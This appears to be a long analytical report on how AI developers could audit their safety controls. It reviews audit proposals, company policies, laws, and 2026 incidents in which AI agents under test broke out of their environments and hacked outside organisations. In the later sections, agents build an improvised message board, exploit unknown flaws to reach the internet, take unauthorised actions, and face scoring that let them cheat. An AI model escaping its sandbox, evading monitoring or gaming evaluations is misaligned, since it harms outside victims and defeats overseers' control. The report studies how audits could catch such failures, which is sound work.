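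Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but a new way to bypass its safeguards can make the findings obsolete. They also don't show whether someone could steal the model's weights. An audit of the surrounding systems can show whether staff would catch a user who bypassed the safeguards, but not how often users manage to bypass them. Auditing governance is cheap because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but a committee with excellent procedures may still approve a dangerous model if it receives incorrect technical information.

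The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the low ones for governance may be too optimistic. Gomez and colleagues reason that decision-making arrangements rarely change, but they also warn that fast growth can upset reporting lines between audits, and mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Governance audits may also cause little disruption only when they find nothing wrong, since telling a board that its chief executive ignored the safety framework would be very disruptive.

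Gomez and colleagues choose specific audits by starting with a possible harm, tracing how it could happen, and listing the controls along the way. For a catastrophic cyberattack using the developer's model, they list five things to audit: the test of the model's hacking ability, the filter that blocks harmful answers, monitoring after release, the response to incidents, and the release decision.

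Their sample plan allows 100 days for the hacking test, 100 for the filter and 80 for incident response. It includes no audit of the release decision, even though they rate governance audits as needing the fewest resources. The plan is only an illustration, but a real developer should probably add such an audit, because a good test is of little use if the people who approve releases can ignore it.

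### Who does the auditing

An in-house team knows the company well and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company. Outsiders may dismiss its work, however, because the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start quickly, has established methods and looks more independent, but the developer would have to share sensitive information with it. The firm may also hesitate to criticise a company that buys its consultancy services.

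Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, which combines the two. They rate it as low-risk for independence, skills and cost, and medium-risk for information security. The main drawback they identify, which their ratings table does not cover, is that the two groups can duplicate work or lose track of who is responsible for a finding. The chief audit executive would also need to know enough to question the specialists.

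Co-sourcing can limit how many people see secrets. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, rather than inspecting all the underlying evidence. This protects secrets but makes the review only as reliable as the answers. In a co-sourced audit, the chief audit executive could check the answers against evidence that the outside auditors weren't allowed to see.

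A developer can change its internal audit arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, moved from fully outsourced internal audit to co-sourcing and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024. Gomez and colleagues use this as evidence that a young company can start quickly with an outside firm and change later. Monzo is only one bank in a closely supervised industry, and its example doesn't show whether the auditing got better. The example is still more encouraging than that of the Illinois agencies that borrowed auditors for years without appointing a head of audit.

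### How often to audit

Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, medium-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is often enough for AI developers' fastest-changing risks. They cite roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between annual audits of an evaluation.

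Quarterly audits would help, but companies rarely do them, even in high-risk industries. A formal audit can last several weeks and takes up the time of both the auditors and the people they audit. If a developer audited its cyber evaluations four times a year, the evaluators might have less time to run them well. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve more frequent audits for the highest risks and for periods after serious incidents or unexpected gains in capability.

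For sudden problems they recommend ad hoc reviews, which take six to eight weeks and usually provide only limited assurance. Although this is quick for an audit, eight weeks is about half the time between an AI developer's major releases. If an employee raised a concern a week before a launch, the company would have to either delay the launch or release the model before the auditors finished. The findings might also have to wait for a board meeting, and the IIA notes that boards commonly meet only a few times a year. Auditors would need a way to reach the board between meetings, and permission to report a serious problem before the full report was ready.

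Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. For example, a program could compare the models running on the company's servers with the list of approved releases and alert the auditors to any that aren't on it. This wouldn't interrupt the researchers much, but it requires a large initial investment and auditors with unusual technical skills. Someone must also check the auditing software, a problem that Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential infinite regress.

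Managers may already have similar software. Compliance staff now often use automated checks that run continuously, according to *Unpicking the three lines*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW. An audit team that only read the safety team's alerts would miss any problem the system failed to flag. The audit team could save money by using the same system, but would have to test it first, perhaps by starting an unapproved model in a controlled setting and checking whether an alert appeared.

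Software is better at checking whether a test took place than whether it was a good test. Continuous auditing could therefore cover approvals, access and logs, leaving auditors more time for evaluations. Gomez and colleagues also note that updating the audit plan during the year takes few resources, mainly the chief audit executive's time.

### Access to secrets

Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but some of what an AI developer holds would be very dangerous if stolen or leaked. Gomez and colleagues suggest dividing auditors into two tiers. Generalists would read policies, governance papers and staff records on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would examine model weights, detailed test results and security incident reports in a clean room, a closed computer environment from which they couldn't copy or send anything. They would have to go to a secure room at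 the company's headquarters to see the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys that protect the weights.

A developer could also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can see. OpenAI set both limits when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they could also give managers a way to interfere with an audit. Gomez and colleagues want the company to log everything that auditors do in a clean room. If the security department keeps the logs while it is being audited, it can see which weaknesses the auditors have noticed and prepare excuses. A limit on how many records auditors may read could stop them from reading enough to find a problem. The board could reduce these risks by approving the limits itself and having someone outside the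 audited department keep the logs.

### The evidence for one evaluation

In an appendix, Gomez and colleagues list the kinds of evidence an auditor would need for reasonable assurance, a stronger conclusion than limited assurance. An auditor could apply the list to the invented network-attack test, in which the safety team counted 20 crashes in 100 attempts as failures and so reported a score of 30%, below the 35% threshold for extra safeguards.

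| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could show | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety framework, board minutes | The 35% threshold applied and the right executive approved the release | Whether the score was right |
| Procedural | Written test method | The method had no rule for crashes | What the evaluators did about them |
| Operational | Interviews, reports of simulated attacks | The evaluators counted crashes as failures and didn't tell the executive | Whether their records were accurate |
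| Technical | Test logs, model weights, history of changes | The score is 37.5% without the crashes, and the tested model is the one in use | Whether a skilled attacker could get more out of the model |

Without the technical evidence, the auditor could give only limited assurance about the score. But the interviews and approval records might be enough to conclude firmly that the executive approved the release without knowing about the crashes. So a developer can't escape every serious finding by refusing to share its logs.

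Gomez and colleagues illustrate the value of operational evidence with Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures, and that these failures contributed to fatal accidents. At an AI developer, an evaluator might admit in an interview that the team stopped investigating software crashes when the launch date was moved up.

The appendix also includes evidence from after release, such as logs of attacks that the company detected and blocked. These could show that the original test was too easy. If the model had failed at a certain kind of attack in every test but later succeeded for a customer, the auditor would want to know what the customer did differently. The auditor could leave out other items on the list, such as bias tests and assessments of personal data, because they have little to do with this evaluation.

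Gomez and colleagues suggest an audit test for each kind of evidence but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose the evaluators wrongly recorded five of the 100 attempts as failures. An auditor who read 20 transcripts chosen at random would miss all five errors about 32% of the time. Reading 45 would cut the chance to just under 5% but take more than twice as long. Five errors could matter a great deal when the reported score is only five percentage points below the threshold, so the auditor would have good reason to read more than 20 transcripts.

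### No headcount and no trial

Neither proposal estimates how many auditors a developer needs. Schuett gives no staffing figures. The closest figures are the days in the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues. These are probably person-days, since 100 working days wouldn't fit into the single quarter that the plan allows, while two auditors could do 100 person-days of work in ten weeks. But Gomez and colleagues chose the figures as an illustration and don't explain them, and a plan with three audits doesn't show how many audits a large developer would need.

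Neither paper reports a trial at an AI developer. Schuett left the internal audit team's daily work to later research and suggested that once a developer had set up such a team, its effects should be studied. Gomez and colleagues described much of the daily work but left open how best to source auditors and how to use continuous auditing in practice.

A developer could learn a lot by auditing a single evaluation and recording how many days the auditors spent, how much of the evaluators' time they took, and how many serious faults they found that the safety team didn't already know about. An outside reviewer should check the results, because the developer would have a reason to exaggerate them. Schuett expects the first developer with an internal audit team to get most of the good publicity. He also notes an old worry that organisations can care more about being seen to have an external audit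 than about whether it achieves anything.

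## What developers disclose and what rules ask of them

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign of internal audit teams at the leading AI developers. Developers have since published more about how they manage risk. Anthropic's documents describe in detail who approves risky decisions, who hears complaints and who reviews the results, but they describe no check that is clearly an internal audit.

### Anthropic's checks on itself

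Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, checks whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations.

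These duties make the officer a manager rather than an auditor. In the invented case of the 20 crashed attempts, the same officer might approve the release, decide that the policy allowed the counting method, and then receive the complaint about that method.

The policy includes other checks:

| Check | Who does it | Who hears the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Every 3–6 months |
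| Handling of reported breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient | Board | Quarterly updates |
| Internal review of the policy's implementation | Not specified | Not specified | "Regularly" |
| Review of procedures | A third party | Not specified | About once a year |
| Full review of a risk report | Outside experts approved by the trust | The public | In certain cases |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects most of Anthropic's directors.)

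The internal review comes closest to internal audit, but Anthropic describes it in a single sentence. It could amount to an internal audit if the reviewers were outside the officer's control and reported to the board, but if they were the officer's own staff and reported to the officer, management would be reviewing its own work.

The third party's yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that Anthropic published its risk reports on time and that the right people approved them, without considering whether the evaluations behind them were any good. Such a review is still worth doing, because Illinois's examiners found many problems just by looking for missing approvals.

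Anthropic partly guards against the officer's conflict of interest. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the possible recipients include at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The board's quarterly updates cover all complaints, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate. But this channel works only if someone notices a problem and reports it, whereas an auditor would also examine releases that nobody had complained about.

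The substance of the risk reports gets more scrutiny. Anthropic's experts draft each report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report, along with the internal criticism, after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

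Sending the criticism to the directors is good practice because it lets them see what staff objected to. But the directors still depend on management to ask the right colleagues, and on those colleagues to find time to check the evidence.

Anthropic also promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share-listing document, gives its workforce as about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so 200 would be just under 4%. One of those readers may well spot a false statement about their own work, but nobody has assigned them to test the report, and they may not have access to the logs behind it.

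A report needs a full review by outside experts only if it covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

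### Auditing against a changing policy

An auditor at Anthropic would often have to judge an argument rather than compare a score with a threshold. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has become too dangerous for its current safeguards. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, criminals couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. An auditor can check whether the argument's evidence is accurate and whether managers answered their critics. But the strength of the argument is a matter of opinion, and an auditor who disagreed with management would have no clear rule to cite.

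These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them regardless of what its competitors do. An auditor would therefore have to separate them from the company's own commitments. If Anthropic fell short of an industry recommendation, the board would probably want to know, but the shortfall wouldn't necessarily be a breach.

Parts of Anthropic's policy are easier to audit. The company promises either to keep its safeguards consistent with what it describes in each risk report or to track and report noteworthy changes. An auditor could list the safeguards in one report, check what the company did over the next few months, and see whether the next report mentioned the differences. Anthropic also promises to review certain decisions to use models internally between reports and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

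The auditor would need to know which version of the policy applied to each decision. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual reviewer might have to apply several sets of rules. The company publishes a log of the changes, and the board must approve each one after consulting the trust. Both steps make it harder for managers to quietly remove a requirement after breaking it.

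Anthropic also plans to gather records of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. The records could give auditors the kind of complete lists that Illinois's IT department failed to provide. But auditors would first have to test whether the records are complete and whether the AI missed problems. They should be especially careful if the searching AI is closely related to the models under suspicion.

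### The board above the auditors

Anthropic has described its board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as its third line, a role that the IIA's Three Lines Model gives to internal auditors. Directors can question a risk report at a meeting, but they are unlikely to read test transcripts or check whether the company tested the same model it released.

Anthropic's board might still protect an audit team well. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company's trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can generally elect and remove the directors who will hold a majority of board seats. If those directors appointed the chief audit executive and set that person's pay, Anthropic's executives would have less power over the audit team than executives at a company whose founder controls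 the board.

But outsiders can't easily tell how secure this arrangement is. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) object that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders' powers to override the trust are poorly understood. (Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, so they have an interest in promoting that model.) The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and thezvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. An auditor who criticised a founder would want to know exactly when that could happen.

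### Few numbers, and little about the other companies' auditors

In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic for the approximate number of technical staff on each of its safety teams. Anthropic named teams working on alignment, interpretability (how models work inside), dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but gave no staff numbers.

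None of the survey's 34 questions concerns internal audit, so a company's answers would show whether it has an audit team only if the company volunteered the information. The institute could fix this by asking who checks the company's evaluations on the board's behalf, how many people do so, and when they last checked each kind of test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also relied on managers and directors. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders oversaw the framework and recommended safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. The group could challenge a product team, but it couldn't independently audit safeguards it had recommended.

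Microsoft linked its framework for advanced models more directly to internal audit. The framework, published in February 2025, is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors can therefore review the framework, but this doesn't show that they have audited a dangerous-capability test or have the skills to do so. Google's framework, published the same month, assigned the review of risky models to internal councils, including one at Google DeepMind on the safety of highly capable AI. Such councils help management make decisions, so they would belong in the second line.

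Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies with established internal audit departments, but nobody can tell from a department's size how much of its time it spends on model evaluations.

In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. It consisted mostly of outside tests for particular dangers and information security certificates. Such a certificate can reassure customers that the company controls access to their data, but the board can't use it to check whether a release followed the company's safety rules.

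### Auditors of the accounts

Companies that sell shares to the public face rules on internal checks, but the rules mainly protect investors from false accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires managers of listed companies to assess their company's controls over financial reporting. The New York Stock Exchange also requires each company listed there to have an internal audit function, which the company may outsource to a firm other than the one that audits its accounts. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Neither exchange specifies how many internal auditors a company must have.

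Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq. The filing it made public on 26 October 2026 brings it under much closer financial scrutiny, but Nasdaq's rules wouldn't require it to have internal auditors. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all trade on Nasdaq, so exchange rules don't require their internal audit departments either. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and expect it to list by early 2027.

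An audit team built for financial controls could be large and independent but of no use for checking model evaluations. Suppose a developer hires 15 auditors before listing its shares. They check that it has recorded revenue in the right quarter, that two people approve large payments, and that former employees can't get into the accounting system. This work helps investors, but the auditors might not notice that a safety team had counted crashed attempts in a way that kept a model's score below the threshold.

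There is some overlap. Auditors who check access to the accounting system could learn to check access to model weights. Listed companies also need controls over what they tell investors, including about risks. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's filing has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that its models may take harmful actions. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, its auditors have a good reason to ask for proof. But they would be checking whether the statement was true, which it could be even if the tests were weak.

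### What the EU and the states require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring internal audit of AI risks. Commitment 8 makes someone such as a chief audit executive responsible for providing assurance to the board, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent.

The word "equivalent" gives companies a lot of discretion. Gomez and colleagues read the commitment as requiring signatories to document who is responsible and report the results to the board, while letting them decide how to organise and source the work. A developer could probably use its own auditors, an outside firm or both. Using the safety team that ran the tests would be harder to justify, since under the Code assurance is a separate duty from supporting and monitoring risk management.

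The Code also requires signatories' boards or similar bodies to oversee the allocation of enough people, money, information and computing power to those responsible for managing risk. Listing these resources is more useful than requiring only "sufficient staff", since an auditor without computing power couldn't rerun part of a large evaluation. The Code doesn't set a number or minimum ratio of auditors, so a regulator that suspected a shortage would have to look at what the auditors had left undone.

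California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer's internal governance ensures that staff carry it out and how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could meet the governance requirement by describing an internal audit team or a committee of managers, and the law sets no staffing level.

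SB 53 may still encourage internal audit indirectly, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who had read an auditor's report before making a statement would be better placed to rely on that exception than one who had only asked the head of research. The law can also discourage audit, since a critical report would make it difficult to claim that nobody knew about a problem. Some lawyers might therefore prefer to keep auditors away from sensitive subjects.

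SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report serious dangers, with updates to senior officers and directors at least every quarter. Anthropic gives its board similar quarterly updates, although it documents its SB 53 compliance separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor could check whether the updates left out any complaints.

Enforcement requires state staff who understand the evidence. Jenner & Block report that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's AI laws. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its handling of dangerous models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance. Poor controls can therefore expose a developer to legal risk under laws that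 were not written for AI.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it too relies mostly on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require a set number of auditors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

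Even a thorough annual outside audit differs from internal audit, because the outside auditor checks compliance only once a year. An internal team could examine a release the week it happened and check a month later whether managers had fixed the faults. The Illinois law might lead some developers to set up internal teams, because someone has to find the records and correct mistakes before the outside auditors arrive, but others may decide that the compulsory audit is enough. Outside examiners have reported the same failings at the state's own IT department every two years since 2019, which is a reason for caution.

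### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's heading as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and contains four layers of controls and audits.

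The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. The first is a set of controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. For the second, the accord includes a promise to "empower an internal team" that ensures the controls are working and "any issues are remediated". Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work and receives reports from the teams operating the controls and from "internal and external auditors and evaluators".

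The internal team checks other people's controls, so it could be an internal audit function. The mention of internal auditors in the last layer suggests that the signatories had something like this in mind, but a company could also give the job to its safety department. The accord doesn't require the team to be independent of management, and The Western Journal quotes nothing about who appoints the team's head or approves its budget.

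An internal team with a duty to ensure that problems are fixed shouldn't audit repairs it designed itself. A company could leave repairs to managers and have the internal team retest them.

The choice between an outside "auditor or evaluator" also matters, because an evaluator might test whether a model can hack into a network without asking who approved its release. The companies promised to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and a capability test alone would hardly satisfy that promise. OpenAI has linked its recent agreements with outside assessors to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two companies could both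 report a successful assessment after doing very different amounts of work.

The accord also lacks the force of law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. For now, a company that never set up its internal team would mainly risk damage to its reputation and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public.

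Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, but they had already signed the EU Code. Meta did the reverse:

| Developer | EU Code's safety chapter, as of August 2025 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Meta | Declined | Signed |

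All seven companies have therefore made at least one public commitment to check their risk controls internally. They could show that they are keeping it without revealing anything useful to an attacker. A company could publish who heads the team responsible, whom that person reports to, how many full-time staff work on model evaluations and deployment controls, and what share of the year's high-risk audits the team finished. The board committee could also state whether it chose the head of the team and whether it had refused any request for more staff.

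## Evaluation incidents of 2026 and what an audit could have caught

By the time six companies signed the White House accord, models from four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed accounts of which controls failed and how staff found out, so we can ask whether an ordinary audit would have found the faults first.

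### OpenAI's missed warnings

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) OpenAI ran the test itself, so it owned both of the controls that failed. The test environment didn't keep the agents in, and earlier warnings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence:

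| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service |
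| 7 July | Cyber evaluations restarted |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to connect the agents with the Hugging Face breach and stop the evaluation |

The first warning came about 46 days before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents built another on 8 July.

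Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to find evidence that its own agents might be the attackers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

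### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own past tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic found all three incidents by the second day of the search.

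The incidents all involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models, separate from the Hugging Face breach. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that Meta also heard from Irregular and made its case public on 5 August. Meta attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective.

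Google's incident took place in May and affected three companies. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, says Irregular informed Google at the end of July. In The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google says it detected the incidents in July. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's warning prompted Google to look.

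Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, but didn't tell the public until the Journal asked in September. It argued that public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. It also compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison is generous to Google, because the three companies hadn't invited it to look.

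One developer's search therefore probably led to the discovery of faults in three other developers' tests. None of the four has said that a routine check found the open connection.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

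The delay in reporting the break-in caused more anger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account, says that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and about four weeks after discovering it.

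OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Victims need to know about a breach early, even if nobody can yet explain how it happened. Australia's own systems had missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why.

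OpenAI could report incidents faster than it reported the Medicare case to Australia. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link between them, and Anthropic told its victims three days after identifying them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August included a plan to settle who decides when to notify affected parties. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare case for more than a week, and it waited another 15 days to tell Australia.

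| Incident | Control that failed | Who owned it | Time before the developer knew | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation; escalation of warnings | OpenAI | 9 days from the start of the breach | Security alert, then contact with the victim |
| Anthropic | Isolation | Anthropic and Irregular | About three months for the earliest case | Search of past runs |
| OpenAI and Meta tests at Irregular | Isolation | Each developer and Irregular | Unclear | Irregular told them |
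| Google | Isolation | Google and Irregular | Two to three months | Irregular told it, or its own detection |
| Medicare portal | Limits on agents' internet use; notice to the victim | OpenAI | About eight weeks | Search of past runs |

### Checking isolation before a run

An auditor looking at Anthropic's hacking tests could have started by asking for proof of the claim that the models had no internet access. The simplest proof is a record of a failed attempt to connect to an outside address from the test machines just before the run. Evaluators or their contractor should make this check before every run. The auditor should check whether the records exist for a sample of runs and repeat the connection test on a few machines.

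This would very probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular, and the auditor wouldn't have needed to know anything about AI. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. An audit in June would have been too late for the April and May cases. But if an audit in 2025 had led Anthropic to require the check before every run, evaluators could have caught the fault in April.

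Searching every run for signs of internet access would have worked far better than reading a random sample of test transcripts. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. Anthropic's search took two days, which suggests that searching every run isn't hard once somebody decides to do it.

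At OpenAI, the connection check might have given false assurance. The environment already blocked direct internet access, so the auditor's attempt to connect would probably have failed and the auditor would have recorded a pass. The agents got around the block through previously unknown software flaws. An auditor could have hired outside hackers to attack the environment, as Schuett suggests, but they might not have found the same flaws.

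An audit of the test's score might have had a better chance. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI's scoring also didn't check whether a model had solved a task in the intended way, so a model could raise its score by cheating. An auditor checking the score would have had good reason to read transcripts from the unsolved tasks. In late June or early July, some of those transcripts would probably have shown agents taking unauthorised actions.

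### Overseeing the contractor

For the tests at Irregular, the auditor could have compared the developer's instructions to the model with the contractor's description of the environment. If the instructions ruled out internet access and the description allowed it, the auditor would have found the misunderstanding from the documents alone. If the contractor had no written description, its absence would also have been an audit finding.

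Isolation from the internet isn't standard in this kind of evaluation. CTech reports that Irregular sometimes enables internet access on purpose to make tests more realistic, since real attackers have it. A developer that assumes its contractor has closed the connection may therefore be wrong even if the contractor has made no mistake.

According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular has a second control, which is normally to check that the fictional company in a test doesn't share a name with a real company or website. In one case Irregular missed a real domain because it wasn't widely known. An auditor might have asked how staff did the check, since looking up whether a domain is registered doesn't depend on how well known it is.

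A contractor's fixes also need checking. Irregular said it had "no active issues today" while its own audit was still under way. A critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Irregular's post lacked dates, named owners for the fixes and any way for outsiders to verify them. Irregular's customers could require all three in their contracts, along with the right to send in their own auditors.

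The four developers could share one independent audit of Irregular's environments, which would cost less than four separate audits. Each developer would then check only that its own instructions matched the set-up. A shared audit would also make it easier to see that a fault affected all four customers, which none of them could see alone.

Meta attributed the error to Irregular in its statement, while Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's approach is more useful to a board. The developer chooses the contractor and supplies a model it suspects may be dangerous, so its directors should want to know why nobody at the company checked the environment.

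### Following a warning upwards

Auditors regularly look for escalation failures like OpenAI's. An auditor would sample past alerts and find out who heard about each one, who decided what to do, and what rule they applied. For the alert of 27 June, the auditor would have asked whether the on-call staff had the authority to let the run continue and whether anyone more senior knew. OpenAI has since said it will write severity-based escalation rules and clarify who may pause a test or approve its restart. This suggests that the rules were probably unclear or incomplete before July, which an auditor could have reported without waiting for an incident.

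An audit that began with the first warning, on 26 May, might have finished too late. Gomez and colleagues recommend reviews of six to eight weeks, so it would have ended between 7 July, when the evaluations restarted, and 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach. A review that began with the 27 June alert would have finished weeks after the breach. To act in time, auditors would have needed either to examine escalation before May or to send the board an interim warning.

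A drill is quicker. An auditor could arrange a false alert, tell only one or two people that it is false, and see whether it reaches someone with the power to stop a test. But a drill mostly tests whether messages get through. On 27 June the on-call staff investigated and connected the activity with the message board and the evaluation, but they misjudged how serious it was. A drill might not have revealed that they would make that mistake.

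The restart on 7 July was probably the best opportunity for an independent check. Two days earlier, responders had found that someone had administrator control of an internal service. Before approving a restart, an executive could have asked for evidence that the agents could no longer reach the internet or each other. An auditor who reviewed how OpenAI had restarted tests after earlier, smaller incidents could have told the board whether anyone normally asked for such evidence.

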